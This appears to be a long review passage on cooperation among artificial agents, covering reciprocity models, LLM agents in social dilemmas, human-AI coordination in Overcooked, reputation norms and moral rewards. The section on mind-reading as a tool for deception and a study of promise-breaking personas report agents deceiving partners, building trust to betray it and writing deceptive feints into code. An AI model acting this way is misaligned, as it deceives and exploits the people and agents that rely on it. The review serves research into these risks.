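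Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the Reciprocator with tit-for-tat and related simple rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simple rules stopped sustaining cooperation once more than 10% of moves were errors, and which rule did best depended on whether the players moved simultaneously or in turn. With the same settings in both versions, the Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested, and it sustained cooperation at two to three times that error rate.

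The simulations gave the Reciprocator an advantage because its initial beliefs covered every type of agent in the tournament. The shared beliefs can also become unmanageable when agents see different parts of what happens. In the worst case, an agent has to track 2ᴺ sets of observers for N agents, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about a quadrillion for fifty.

The formula also implies that a Reciprocator stops valuing an unconditional altruist's payoff once it recognizes the altruist, because the altruist has a different utility function. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe their agent as a "parochial cooperator" that cares only about its own type. In private interactions it takes a long time to recognize altruists, because they behave like fellow Reciprocators. It recognizes them faster in public, where it sees them helping agents that everyone knows to be selfish. It then has no reason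 to avoid exploiting them, a flaw it shares with agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

### Language-model agents that test hypotheses

A language model can write its own list of possible partner types. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around GPT-4 that describes its partner's strategy in plain language, for example "always defects". It keeps several such hypotheses at once, uses each to predict the partner's next move, and scores them by the rule

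V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent treats a hypothesis as confirmed once V reaches 0.7, and plans around it until V falls below that level. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row, which take it to 0.76. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23. This makes the agent quick to notice a change of strategy, but much less forgiving of a single surprise than the Reciprocator.

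Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments, against 30 sets of scripted or trained partners. In a two-player version of rock, paper, scissors, it beat every other method against every opponent. It also came first with every partner in a shared kitchen, where its lead was largest with partners competent enough to be worth adapting to.

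The results were more mixed in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent earned more than the other language-model agents, including one that differed only in lacking the theory-of-mind module. With some partners that began by defecting, it defected in return until they started cooperating, and then cooperated too. But OPRE, an older reinforcement-learning method, earned the most overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE moved around the map more efficiently, whereas GPT-4 often crossed it to fetch things available nearby. They also note that a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without identifying the partner's strategy.

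The researchers removed parts of the module one at a time to find out which ones mattered. GPT-4 guessed the right strategy inconsistently when it relied on reasoning alone, and scoring its guesses against the partner's next move improved its results. The researchers ran this test only in rock, paper, scissors, so the most detailed evidence for the module comes from a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A newer model may need less of this help, and even GPT-4 began to take turns in Akata and colleagues' experiment once it had to predict its partner's move first.

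### Cooking with people

Human partners pose a different problem, because they have not trained with the agent and do not share its habits. Much of the research uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both cooks get the same reward, so neither can gain by defecting, and the remaining difficulty is predicting the other cook.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that playing against itself prepares an agent for competition but not for teamwork. An opponent's mistake can only help in a game like Go, but when two cooks share a kitchen, an unexpected move by one makes both do worse. An agent trained only with copies of itself acts as if everyone will move as it does.

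The researchers recorded around 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players' moves, and then trained an agent to play alongside this human model. Agents trained only with other agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but far worse with a simulated person. With 60 real people the gap was smaller, but the agent trained with the human model still scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two.

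In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data walked in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while their partner filled the other. Carroll and colleagues think the gap narrowed with real people because they learned to work around these habits, which the simulated person could not do.

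The human model in this experiment predicted only the next move, without representing beliefs or intentions. It was also crude enough to get stuck walking into things, so the researchers had to add a rule that made it take a random step. It still helped, which is good evidence that agents need some experience of partners unlike themselves, but weaker evidence that those partners have to resemble humans.

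In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested whether training with varied partners was enough to prepare an agent to work with people. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 of these frozen partners, a method they called fictitious co-play. The separately trained agents had developed different habits, and the early versions stood in for unskilled partners.

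In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soups than an agent trained on a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Most of the improvement came from including unskilled partners in its training. With a simulated human, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully skilled partners. The human model was built from five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers kept for testing, so an agent trained on a richer model might have done as well as the new one.

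Training with partners who differ in skill and habit does not prepare an agent for partners who differ in their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent ignored this and added onions, which produced a mixed soup that nobody had ordered. All its training partners had been trying to maximize the same score, so it had never needed to work out what a partner wanted. Theory of mind is meant for tasks like inferring a partner's preference from a few trips to the tomato crate.

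Carroll and colleagues had suggested another possibility, that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn habits that people share. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in kitchens randomly generated by software that could produce about 10¹⁷ of them.

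A simpler game shows why this might work. Two agents on a grid must each reach a different green square. A pair trained together on one grid may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a stranger who learned the opposite. An agent trained with fictitious co-play can handle partners with either habit but fails when the squares move. If the squares move in every episode, no fixed habit works, so the agent has to watch where its partner is heading.

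Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained by fictitious co-play, scored zero in 100 unfamiliar kitchens. Jha and colleagues then tested their agent with 80 people in two difficult kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than fictitious co-play agents trained in those kitchens, but lower than agents trained there with a method called E3T. Yet people rated Jha and colleagues' agent as the better partner. It bumped into them least, and they found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Jha and colleagues think that adapting to people lowered its score somewhat, because people sometimes follow poor plans.

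These experiments make it doubtful that an agent needs an explicit model of its partner to work well with people. But E3T, which scored highest, trains a network to predict its partner's actions. Its lead could come from that network or from its practice in the test kitchens, and the study can't separate the two.

### People exploit cooperative machines

In Overcooked, a person cannot profit at the machine's expense. Where interests conflict, *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) offers some early encouragement. It describes a learning algorithm that established cooperation with people in five repeated games. The evidence from single encounters is less encouraging.

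Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared about 600 people in Japan with a similar number from an American study published in 2021. They used two games, a trust game and a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In both games, participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

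| Share of people who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, responding to trust, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, responding to trust, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The American responders in the trust game took the 100 points because they were willing to exploit a machine, though most would not exploit a person. Fear cannot explain their choice, because they already knew that the AI had trusted them. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI later rated their guilt at an average of 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan.

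None of the differences between humans and AI in the Japanese data were statistically significant, though the trust game result leans the same way as the American one, and a larger study might find a small effect. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The text introducing the AI also didn't mention anyone who would bear its losses. People might be more considerate towards an agent if they knew it was spending someone else's money.

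An agent that always cooperates is therefore a poor representative for its user, at least among Americans. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, looked for a disposition that would do better. They had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchange messages before choosing. Some played with people and others with language-model agents, and they knew which. Each agent had one of three personas. A cooperative agent tried to help the human, a selfish one pursued its own interest, and a fair one balanced its own interest against the group's, with slightly more weight on its own.

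People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, even though those agents kept every promise, and least with selfish ones. Most pairs agreed in their messages to cooperate, but people broke the agreement more often when the agent was cooperative than when it was fair. The best predictor of a person's cooperation was how much they thought other participants were cooperating. With fair agents, people expected a lot of cooperation from others. With cooperative agents, their estimates split between high and low, as though some assumed that others would exploit the agents.

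Among the three personas that Wang and colleagues tested, people cooperated most with the fair one, which occasionally broke promises. It would be a mistake to build promise-breaking into an agent on this evidence, because the personas also differed in how they wrote and how often they cooperated, and the experiment did not include a fair agent that always kept its promises. An agent could also protect itself honestly, by promising to cooperate only if the other side does too. Because partners changed every round, the experiment could not show how people respond to a machine that remembers what they did.

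### Mind-reading as a tool for deception

An agent that can infer what its partner expects can also work out which false expectations in its partner would benefit it. Qi and Vul's most successful agent was selfish, and Cross and colleagues' agent used one module both to adapt to a fellow cook and to beat predictable opponents at rock, paper, scissors.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the Reciprocator is hard to fool, because the only way to look like a conditional cooperator is to behave like one. An impostor loses its standing after a few defections. This argument is convincing for partners that cheat regularly, but less so for one that does small favours and waits for a large one in return. In the worked example, two small favours raise the Reciprocator's belief that its partner is a conditional cooperator to 0.95. It would then give up 90 points so that its partner gains 100,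 and a patient cheat could take the 100 and leave. The tournaments included strategies designed for extortion, but the selfish agents considered only their immediate payoff, so none of them tried to build up trust in order to betray it.

One possible defence is to let agents read each other's code, since programs can be inspected directly in a way that human minds can't. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents write short programs to play social dilemmas for them. Before writing a new version, each agent saw its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to deceive where it helped, some to maximize their payoff without deceiving, and some simply to maximize it. The agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not score much higher than their opponents.

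Language models can misjudge how a program will behave even when they read its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled every name in the code.

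Perfect prediction can help both players or harm both, depending on the game. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analysed games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and so learn what it will do. If the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation makes better outcomes possible for both. But they prove that in some other games, adding the option to simulate leaves both players strictly worse off.

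Inspection also requires a strategy that the partner can read, but a language-model agent's strategy lies in billions of weights that no partner can interpret in this way. The agent could instead write a short program to act for it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, where the game software ran whatever each agent submitted. Outside the laboratory, a partner would need someone to guarantee that the program it read is the one that runs.

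## Can reputation, norms and punishment sustain cooperation among artificial agents?

An agent that can't read a stranger's code may still be able to find out how the stranger has treated others. People rely heavily on this information. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) argues that family ties and repeated dealings cannot explain how humans cooperate in groups of thousands or millions, because relatives are too few and tit-for-tat tends to collapse in larger groups. Cooperation among strangers depends on others noticing a defection and on the defector suffering for it.

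Punishing a defector usually leaves the punisher worse off. Everyone benefits when someone punishes a free-rider, so each member of the group would rather leave the job to others. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. A group can solve it by appointing a single punisher, who cannot leave the job to anyone else. Punishing can also make up for the punisher's loss if it shows onlookers that the punisher is trustworthy. Another proposal is for would-be punishers to announce their intention and act only if enough others announce it too.

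Some sanctions require no sacrifice from the enforcer. In one model that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, people who don't contribute to a public good lose their claim to help from neighbours. A neighbour who refuses to help them avoids the burden of helping and keeps a good reputation. In one Fijian community, enforcers even gain from punishing. A family that had broken the village's rule against working on Sundays lost cooking pots and crops to thieves while it was away, and someone burned one of its fields. Villagers would normally have tracked down the culprits, but they didn't because the family was in bad standing.

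These sanctions can uphold any costly rule, including food taboos and harmful customs. Under the same conditions, one group can cooperate while another remains stuck in universal defection. Henrich and Muthukrishna think rivalry between groups helps cooperative norms spread.

The Centre for Human Progress points out that who bears the burden of punishing others among artificial agents depends on how the agents are designed. This is a useful difference from people.

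### When it pays to help a stranger

Indirect reciprocity, helping those known to have helped others, works only if word gets around. Suppose a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, and that donors help everyone except those they know to have refused someone. An agent that refuses saves c. When it next needs help, the donor it meets knows about the refusal with probability q, and in that case the agent misses out on b. Refusing therefore costs qb on average, and helping pays when

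qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b

For reputation to sustain cooperation, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation must be above one half if a gift doubles in value on its way to the recipient, or above one third if it triples. This simple model assumes that each refusal puts one future gift at risk. Publishing agents' records raises that chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and letting agents change their names lowers it.

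Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop indirect reciprocity without being told to. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units and played a Donor Game for twelve rounds. In each round, agents were paired, the donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received double that amount. Agents alternated between roles and never met the same partner twice, so they could not repay each other directly.

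Vallinder and Hughes had each agent write a short strategy before playing. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations, as a simplified model of users replacing agents that do badly. If every agent always gave away everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

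Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while GPT-4o groups became less so in all five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved for a while and then declined sharply. In randomly chosen strategies from the first and last generations, the opening gift rose from 40% to 62% of an agent's units with Claude and fell from 20% to 6% with GPT-4o.

The inequality cannot explain this gap. After the first round, every donor saw what the recipient had last given, so q was effectively 1 and a doubled gift easily satisfied the inequality. The inequality shows when generosity can last in a group that already rewards it, but a group may never start rewarding it. Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial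 generosity must pass a threshold, though five runs are too few to locate one.

In further runs, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups ended richer than in runs without this option, Gemini's ended much poorer, and GPT-4o's barely changed. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in only 0.06%, so Claude's punishments can hardly have had much direct effect. The threat of punishment may have kept Claude agents generous, or these runs may have happened to start better. All three models date from 2024, and each group used only one model.

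### When is it right to refuse help?

The simplest way to track reputation is image scoring, which raises an agent's score when it helps and lowers it when it refuses. But an agent that refuses to help a known defector lowers its own score, so it has a reason to help everyone, and once most agents do, defectors do well again. Vallinder and Hughes therefore also showed donors how the recipient's previous partner had behaved, and so on for up to three steps, because a small gift should be judged differently if it went to an agent that had itself given little. When they cut this record to one step, cooperation weakened among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents.

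More elaborate norms take the recipient's reputation into account. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which norms language models apply. They gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short cases in which someone helps, or refuses to help, a person with a good or bad reputation, and asked whether the potential helper now deserved a good or bad reputation. They then simulated 100 people who judged each other by a given norm and copied whichever strategy earned more. The strategies were to help everyone, help nobody, or help only people with good reputations.

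In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) tested the same norms on 500 agents that learned by trial and error. The agents played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and saw only their own reputation and their partner's.

Under all four norms in the table, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing to help one counts as bad. The norms differ only in how they classify helping or refusing a bad recipient. The cooperation rates come from Pires and colleagues' simulation, with a benefit five times the cost and everyone sharing the same opinions. The last column gives Chiva Gil's result.

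| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation among simulated people | 500 learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% | Cooperate |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% | Cooperate |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% | Defect |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% | Defect |

Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a bad recipient comes away with a bad reputation, whatever they do, and bad reputations spread.

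Nearly all the language models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but they disagreed about refusing them. Earlier models tended to condemn this refusal, as image scoring does, while many newer ones excused it, which moved them towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Pires and colleagues estimate that most of the models' norms would sustain cooperation in 50 to 75% of interactions. GPT-4o's norm would sustain less cooperation than its position near simple standing suggests, because the model sometimes approved of refusing a good recipient.

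This ranking depends on everyone sharing one opinion of each person. When the simulated people formed their own opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. If two observers disagree about a recipient, stern judging makes them disagree about the donor too, and the disagreement spreads. Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation, and it sustained moderate cooperation. Cooperation also broke down with the Bayesian Reciprocator when observers misread what they saw. A platform with one shared record can use a more discriminating norm than a network of agents that each keep their own.

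Instructions changed the models' judgments, though not always helpfully. When Pires and colleagues told the models their goal was to maximize cooperation, every model tested moved towards image scoring, which does worse than simple standing when there is a shared record. Asking the models what would happen if everyone followed their rule had no consistent effect, and Llama 3.1 8B responded by rating everybody bad. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, which would be a serious defect in a rating system. The simulation assumes that people adopt all of a model's verdicts, so it probably overstates how much the models could change human cooperation.

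Chiva Gil's learning agents had a tipping point, much like the one Vallinder and Hughes suspected. At first, defectors competed with agents that helped only partners in good standing. Once enough agents discriminated, the whole population moved quickly to cooperation. This took fewer such agents under stern judging than under simple standing. Whether a population reached that point also depended on the learning algorithm, which may explain why earlier studies of reputation among learning agents were more pessimistic. These are preliminary results from a doctoral project, and a central system assigned every reputation.

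### Learning what the group punishes

Agents can punish directly as well as withhold help from those with bad reputations. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put learning agents in a world with a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed. Agents learned to avoid the berry better when others punished them for eating it, because immediate punishment is easier to connect with the berry than delayed illness. The penalties in Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents helped for the same reason.

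Adding a pointless taboo against a harmless berry improved the group's returns further. Köster and colleagues explain that the extra rule helped agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general, which made them better at enforcing the one that mattered. This may be one reason human societies have so many seemingly pointless rules about food and clothing.

In that experiment the designers decided what was taboo. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had agents work it out for themselves. Every agent could see a public record of each occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. From this record, each agent trained its own classifier, a network that estimates the probability that the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent then received an intrinsic reward:

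- +α for punishing when the estimate was at least 50%
- −β for punishing when the estimate was below 50%
- 0 for not punishing

In the main experiments β was twice α. This reward addresses the second-order free-rider problem by design, because agents gain from enforcing whatever the group already enforces. It also needs less information than inequity aversion, since agents don't have to see each other's rewards. People could take part too. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn local customs from a database of human drivers' honks at them.

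They tested the agents in two games where agents had to work and also coordinate on the same kind of work. In one, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and half from green. In the other, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one kind. An agent's colour showed what work it had last done, and grey usually meant it had been eating instead.

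Agents with the classifier were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more even after subtracting the harm from punishments. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from punishing different behaviour. In the berry game, an agent could now expect less punishment if it switched from free-riding to planting the dominant colour.

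The classifier amplifies whatever pattern appears early, including bad ones. In some runs, the agents happened to plant a lot of blue berries at the start and punished those that did not. The group ended up growing blue, which no agent preferred. The same sanctions would have supported red or green, so Henrich and Muthukrishna's point about human norms also applies here.

Another weakness is that Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier partway through. When its training continued, the group's returns rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will disapprove. But a frozen classifier could not adapt to changes in what the group disapproves of, which would be a problem for agents that stay in use for years. Agents that learned only from punishments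 they observed themselves still outperformed ordinary learners, though by a smaller margin.

### Four institutions compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers can each gain by slightly undercutting the other until both prices hit the bottom. Six language models played every game in all combinations, with instructions to maximize their own points. Each game came in a plain single-round version and with one of these mechanisms added:

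- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, and each agent sees its partner's recent history. A fuller version adds the histories of the partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** agents can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

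A contract can remove the dilemma. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives that cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also earns 2, which is more than the 1 for mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Another option is a mediator that cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate their choice to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating earns a player 3 if the other also delegates, and otherwise earns the same as defecting.

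Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, then the agents voted and played under the winning proposal. In the table, 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Average after switching |
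|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 11% | 9% | 14% | −13% | 9% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 62% | 63% | 59% | 50% | 54% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | 38% | 28% | 33% | 34% | 40% | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | 27% | 15% | 28% | 26% | 32% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 86% | 87% | 76% | 24% | 58% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 56% | 106% | 83% | 45% | 78% | 100% |

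The averages also include a version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning first. A model can score above 100% by collecting payments from others. Claude did relatively badly under contracts, where Tewolde and colleagues found that it was sometimes "overly nice" to partners that defected. GPT-4o gained the least from mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it recognized that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random to stay unpredictable.

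Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. They cooperated far less than some of the models Affonso tested, probably in part because they were instructed to maximize their own points. With a mechanism, competition between models helped cooperation, because free-riders scored lower than cooperators and users who switched to the highest-scoring model ended up with a cooperative one.

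Reputation was the weakest mechanism, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four can sustain full cooperation among rational players. For reputation, the strongest form of the proof requires the fuller history. With the shorter history, reputation achieved about two thirds of the possible gain in the trust game but only 4% in the traveller's dilemma. Before anyone had a record, most models undercut in the traveller's dilemma and free-rode in the public goods game at least half the time. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires.

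In CoopEval, the fuller history lowered earnings in all four games, whereas a longer record had helped Vallinder and Hughes' agents. Those agents played only with copies of themselves and could refine their strategies over ten generations, while the CoopEval agents met unfamiliar models and had to interpret the extra information immediately. Tewolde and colleagues suggest the models handle long histories poorly.

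Reputation may still work for language models. CoopEval gave agents raw histories and left each one to decide what counted as bad behaviour. In Chiva Gil's population, agents used a shared norm to label every action good or bad, and two of the norms produced cooperation even though the agents were far less sophisticated than any language model. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with built-in norms to future work.

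### Do the agents or the institutions deserve the credit?

Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it is meant to work on agents that care only about themselves. Their results support that description. The same models with the same selfish instruction went from 7% to 80% of the possible gain when they could sign contracts, and their written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as in their own interest. Since the contracts made the difference, a designer who removed them should expect the agents to defect again.

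The institution does not fully explain the results, however. Vallinder and Hughes' Claude and GPT-4o groups played under identical rules, yet cooperation moved in opposite directions. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism in CoopEval, so the agents still have to coordinate on the better outcome. With contracts, they also had to design the institution. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weak model could benefit from a stronger one's contract. The software enforced the payments automatically, whereas firms would need a court or a platform to do so.

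In other studies, it is harder to separate the agents from the institution. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents enforce norms because of a reward inside each agent, but that reward doesn't specify what to punish until the group starts punishing something. If a platform used a language model to rate its members, the model's judgments would be the institution, and replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku with Llama 3.3 70B would change the rules for everyone.

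Among people, institutions also leave lasting habits. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that 85% of Fijian villagers accepted an offer of only a tenth of the money in the ultimatum game, an offer that over 70% of American adults outside universities rejected. The Fijians who made the offers therefore had little punishment to fear, yet they were fairly generous. They seem to have brought their village's norms into the experiment. To find out whether artificial agents do the same, researchers could train them under a reputation system and then observe them where nobody keeps records. The studies described here did not try this. For now, platform operators who control enforcement can get cooperation from agents whose motives they do not know, but a user who sends an agent to many platforms cannot count on it to behave as well where there is no enforcement.

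## Can moral principles be trained into agents as rewards?

An agent that works on many platforms needs a reason to behave well that does not depend on any of them. A designer can try to provide one by rewarding the agent during training for following a moral principle. Such principles come from theories of how people ought to behave, unlike social preferences such as inequity aversion, which researchers measure from people's actual behavior.

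### Between fixed rules and learned values

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places the ways of making machines moral on a scale. The scale runs from explicit rules written by programmers to values that a system learns from what people do or prefer, without anyone stating a principle. The best-known example of learning values this way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

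Explicit rules are easy to inspect, and a regulator can tell when a system has broken one. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and rules can conflict. Tennant and colleagues give an example from Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot stands still, putting its human colleagues in danger, because moving in either direction would make it more likely to break one of its laws.

Learned values adapt better to new situations and can capture preferences that people find hard to put into words. But nobody knows exactly what the system has learned. It may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, and an attacker can corrupt it by tampering with the training data.

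Tennant and colleagues argue for hybrid methods, in which a designer states the principle and the agent learns from experience how to act on it. Constitutional AI, which uses written principles, is one example. Another method turns a moral theory into an intrinsic reward.

### Moral theories as formulas

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives formulas for three families of moral theory. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total good it produces, and deontology by whether it respects a duty or rule. Virtue ethics focuses on character, such as whether a person is fair or kind. The table uses the formulas and the earlier payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 to show what each agent receives for one round.

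| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rule-following, if the partner cooperated last round | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Rule-following, if the partner defected last round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating gives it 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 2 against a defector, so it should always cooperate.

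The rule-following agent must not defect on a partner who cooperated in the last round. Its reward is −5 when it breaks this rule and 0 otherwise. Since this moral reward replaces the game's payoffs, even a tiny penalty would be enough. If the agent also kept its payoffs, the penalty would have to be above 1, because defecting always gains 1 point in this game. An agent with both rewards would still gain by defecting on a partner who had just defected, so it would behave much like tit-for-tat.

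The last two agents each represent a virtue. The equality agent's reward is 1 − |own payoff − partner's payoff| / (own payoff + partner's payoff), which is as high for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation. The kindness agent receives a fixed bonus for cooperating with anyone. Tennant and colleagues also built an agent that got half its reward from each virtue.

### How the moral learners behaved

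Tennant and colleagues trained pairs of these agents over 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, and repeated each pairing 100 times. The utilitarian, rule-following, kind and mixed-virtue agents always ended up cooperating with each other. The selfish agent exploited all four in every run.

The equality agent avoided this by defecting against the selfish agent, but two equality agents settled into mutual defection half the time. They also produced less equality than the agents that weren't aiming for it, though they slowly learned to cooperate with longer training.

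The selfish agent could exploit the rule-following one, which is odd because the rule forbids defecting only against a partner who has just cooperated. The rule-following agent nevertheless kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Its reward cannot explain this, because after a defection both choices are worth exactly 0, now and in later rounds. The result probably depends on how the software breaks ties, but someone who watched only the agent's behaviour might have concluded that it had learned to forgive.

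In Stag Hunt, a selfish agent earns more by cooperating with a reliable partner than by exploiting it (5 points instead of 4 in this version). Yet it cooperated with the four reliably moral agents in only a little over half the runs. While a partner is still choosing at random, both options earn 3 points on average, so early luck may have decided what the selfish agent learned.

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 learning agents that chose partners based on each agent's last move. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of eight others. Four of the types were antisocial, including one that received a bonus for betraying cooperators.

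When utilitarian or kind agents formed the majority, about 70% of agents were cooperating by the end. Eleven of the 16 agents in these populations had a prosocial reward, so the rate would be about 69% if those 11 cooperated and the other five defected. Selfish agents did mostly keep defecting. They cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, when the majority were equality agents, which gain nothing by cooperating with a defector.

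With a rule-following majority, cooperation reached only 60%, although the rule-following agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They tended to choose aggressive partners, who exploited them. They may have learned to do this because it reduced their fines. Every agent made a random move 5% of the time, and a rule-following agent that randomly defected on a cooperative partner was fined 5. It was never fined for defecting on a partner that had just defected, so the easiest way to avoid fines was to avoid cooperative partners.

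Language models face a similar risk. Backmann and colleagues cite research in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could also make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

### Moral rewards for a language model

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used utilitarian and rule-following rewards to adjust the weights of Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, as it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. The payoffs were the same as in the table above, and no person had to rate the model's answers.

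One version received the game's payoffs minus a fine of 3 points for defecting on a partner that had just cooperated. With the fine, defecting earned 1 point if the partner cooperated again, while cooperating earned 3. If the partner defected this time, defecting earned −2 and cooperating earned 0.

Moral rewards could also reverse earlier training. Tennant and colleagues first trained the model on the game's payoffs until it played selfishly. They then switched to a moral reward, and the model unlearned the selfish strategy. This is useful because developers usually start from a model that already has learned behaviors.

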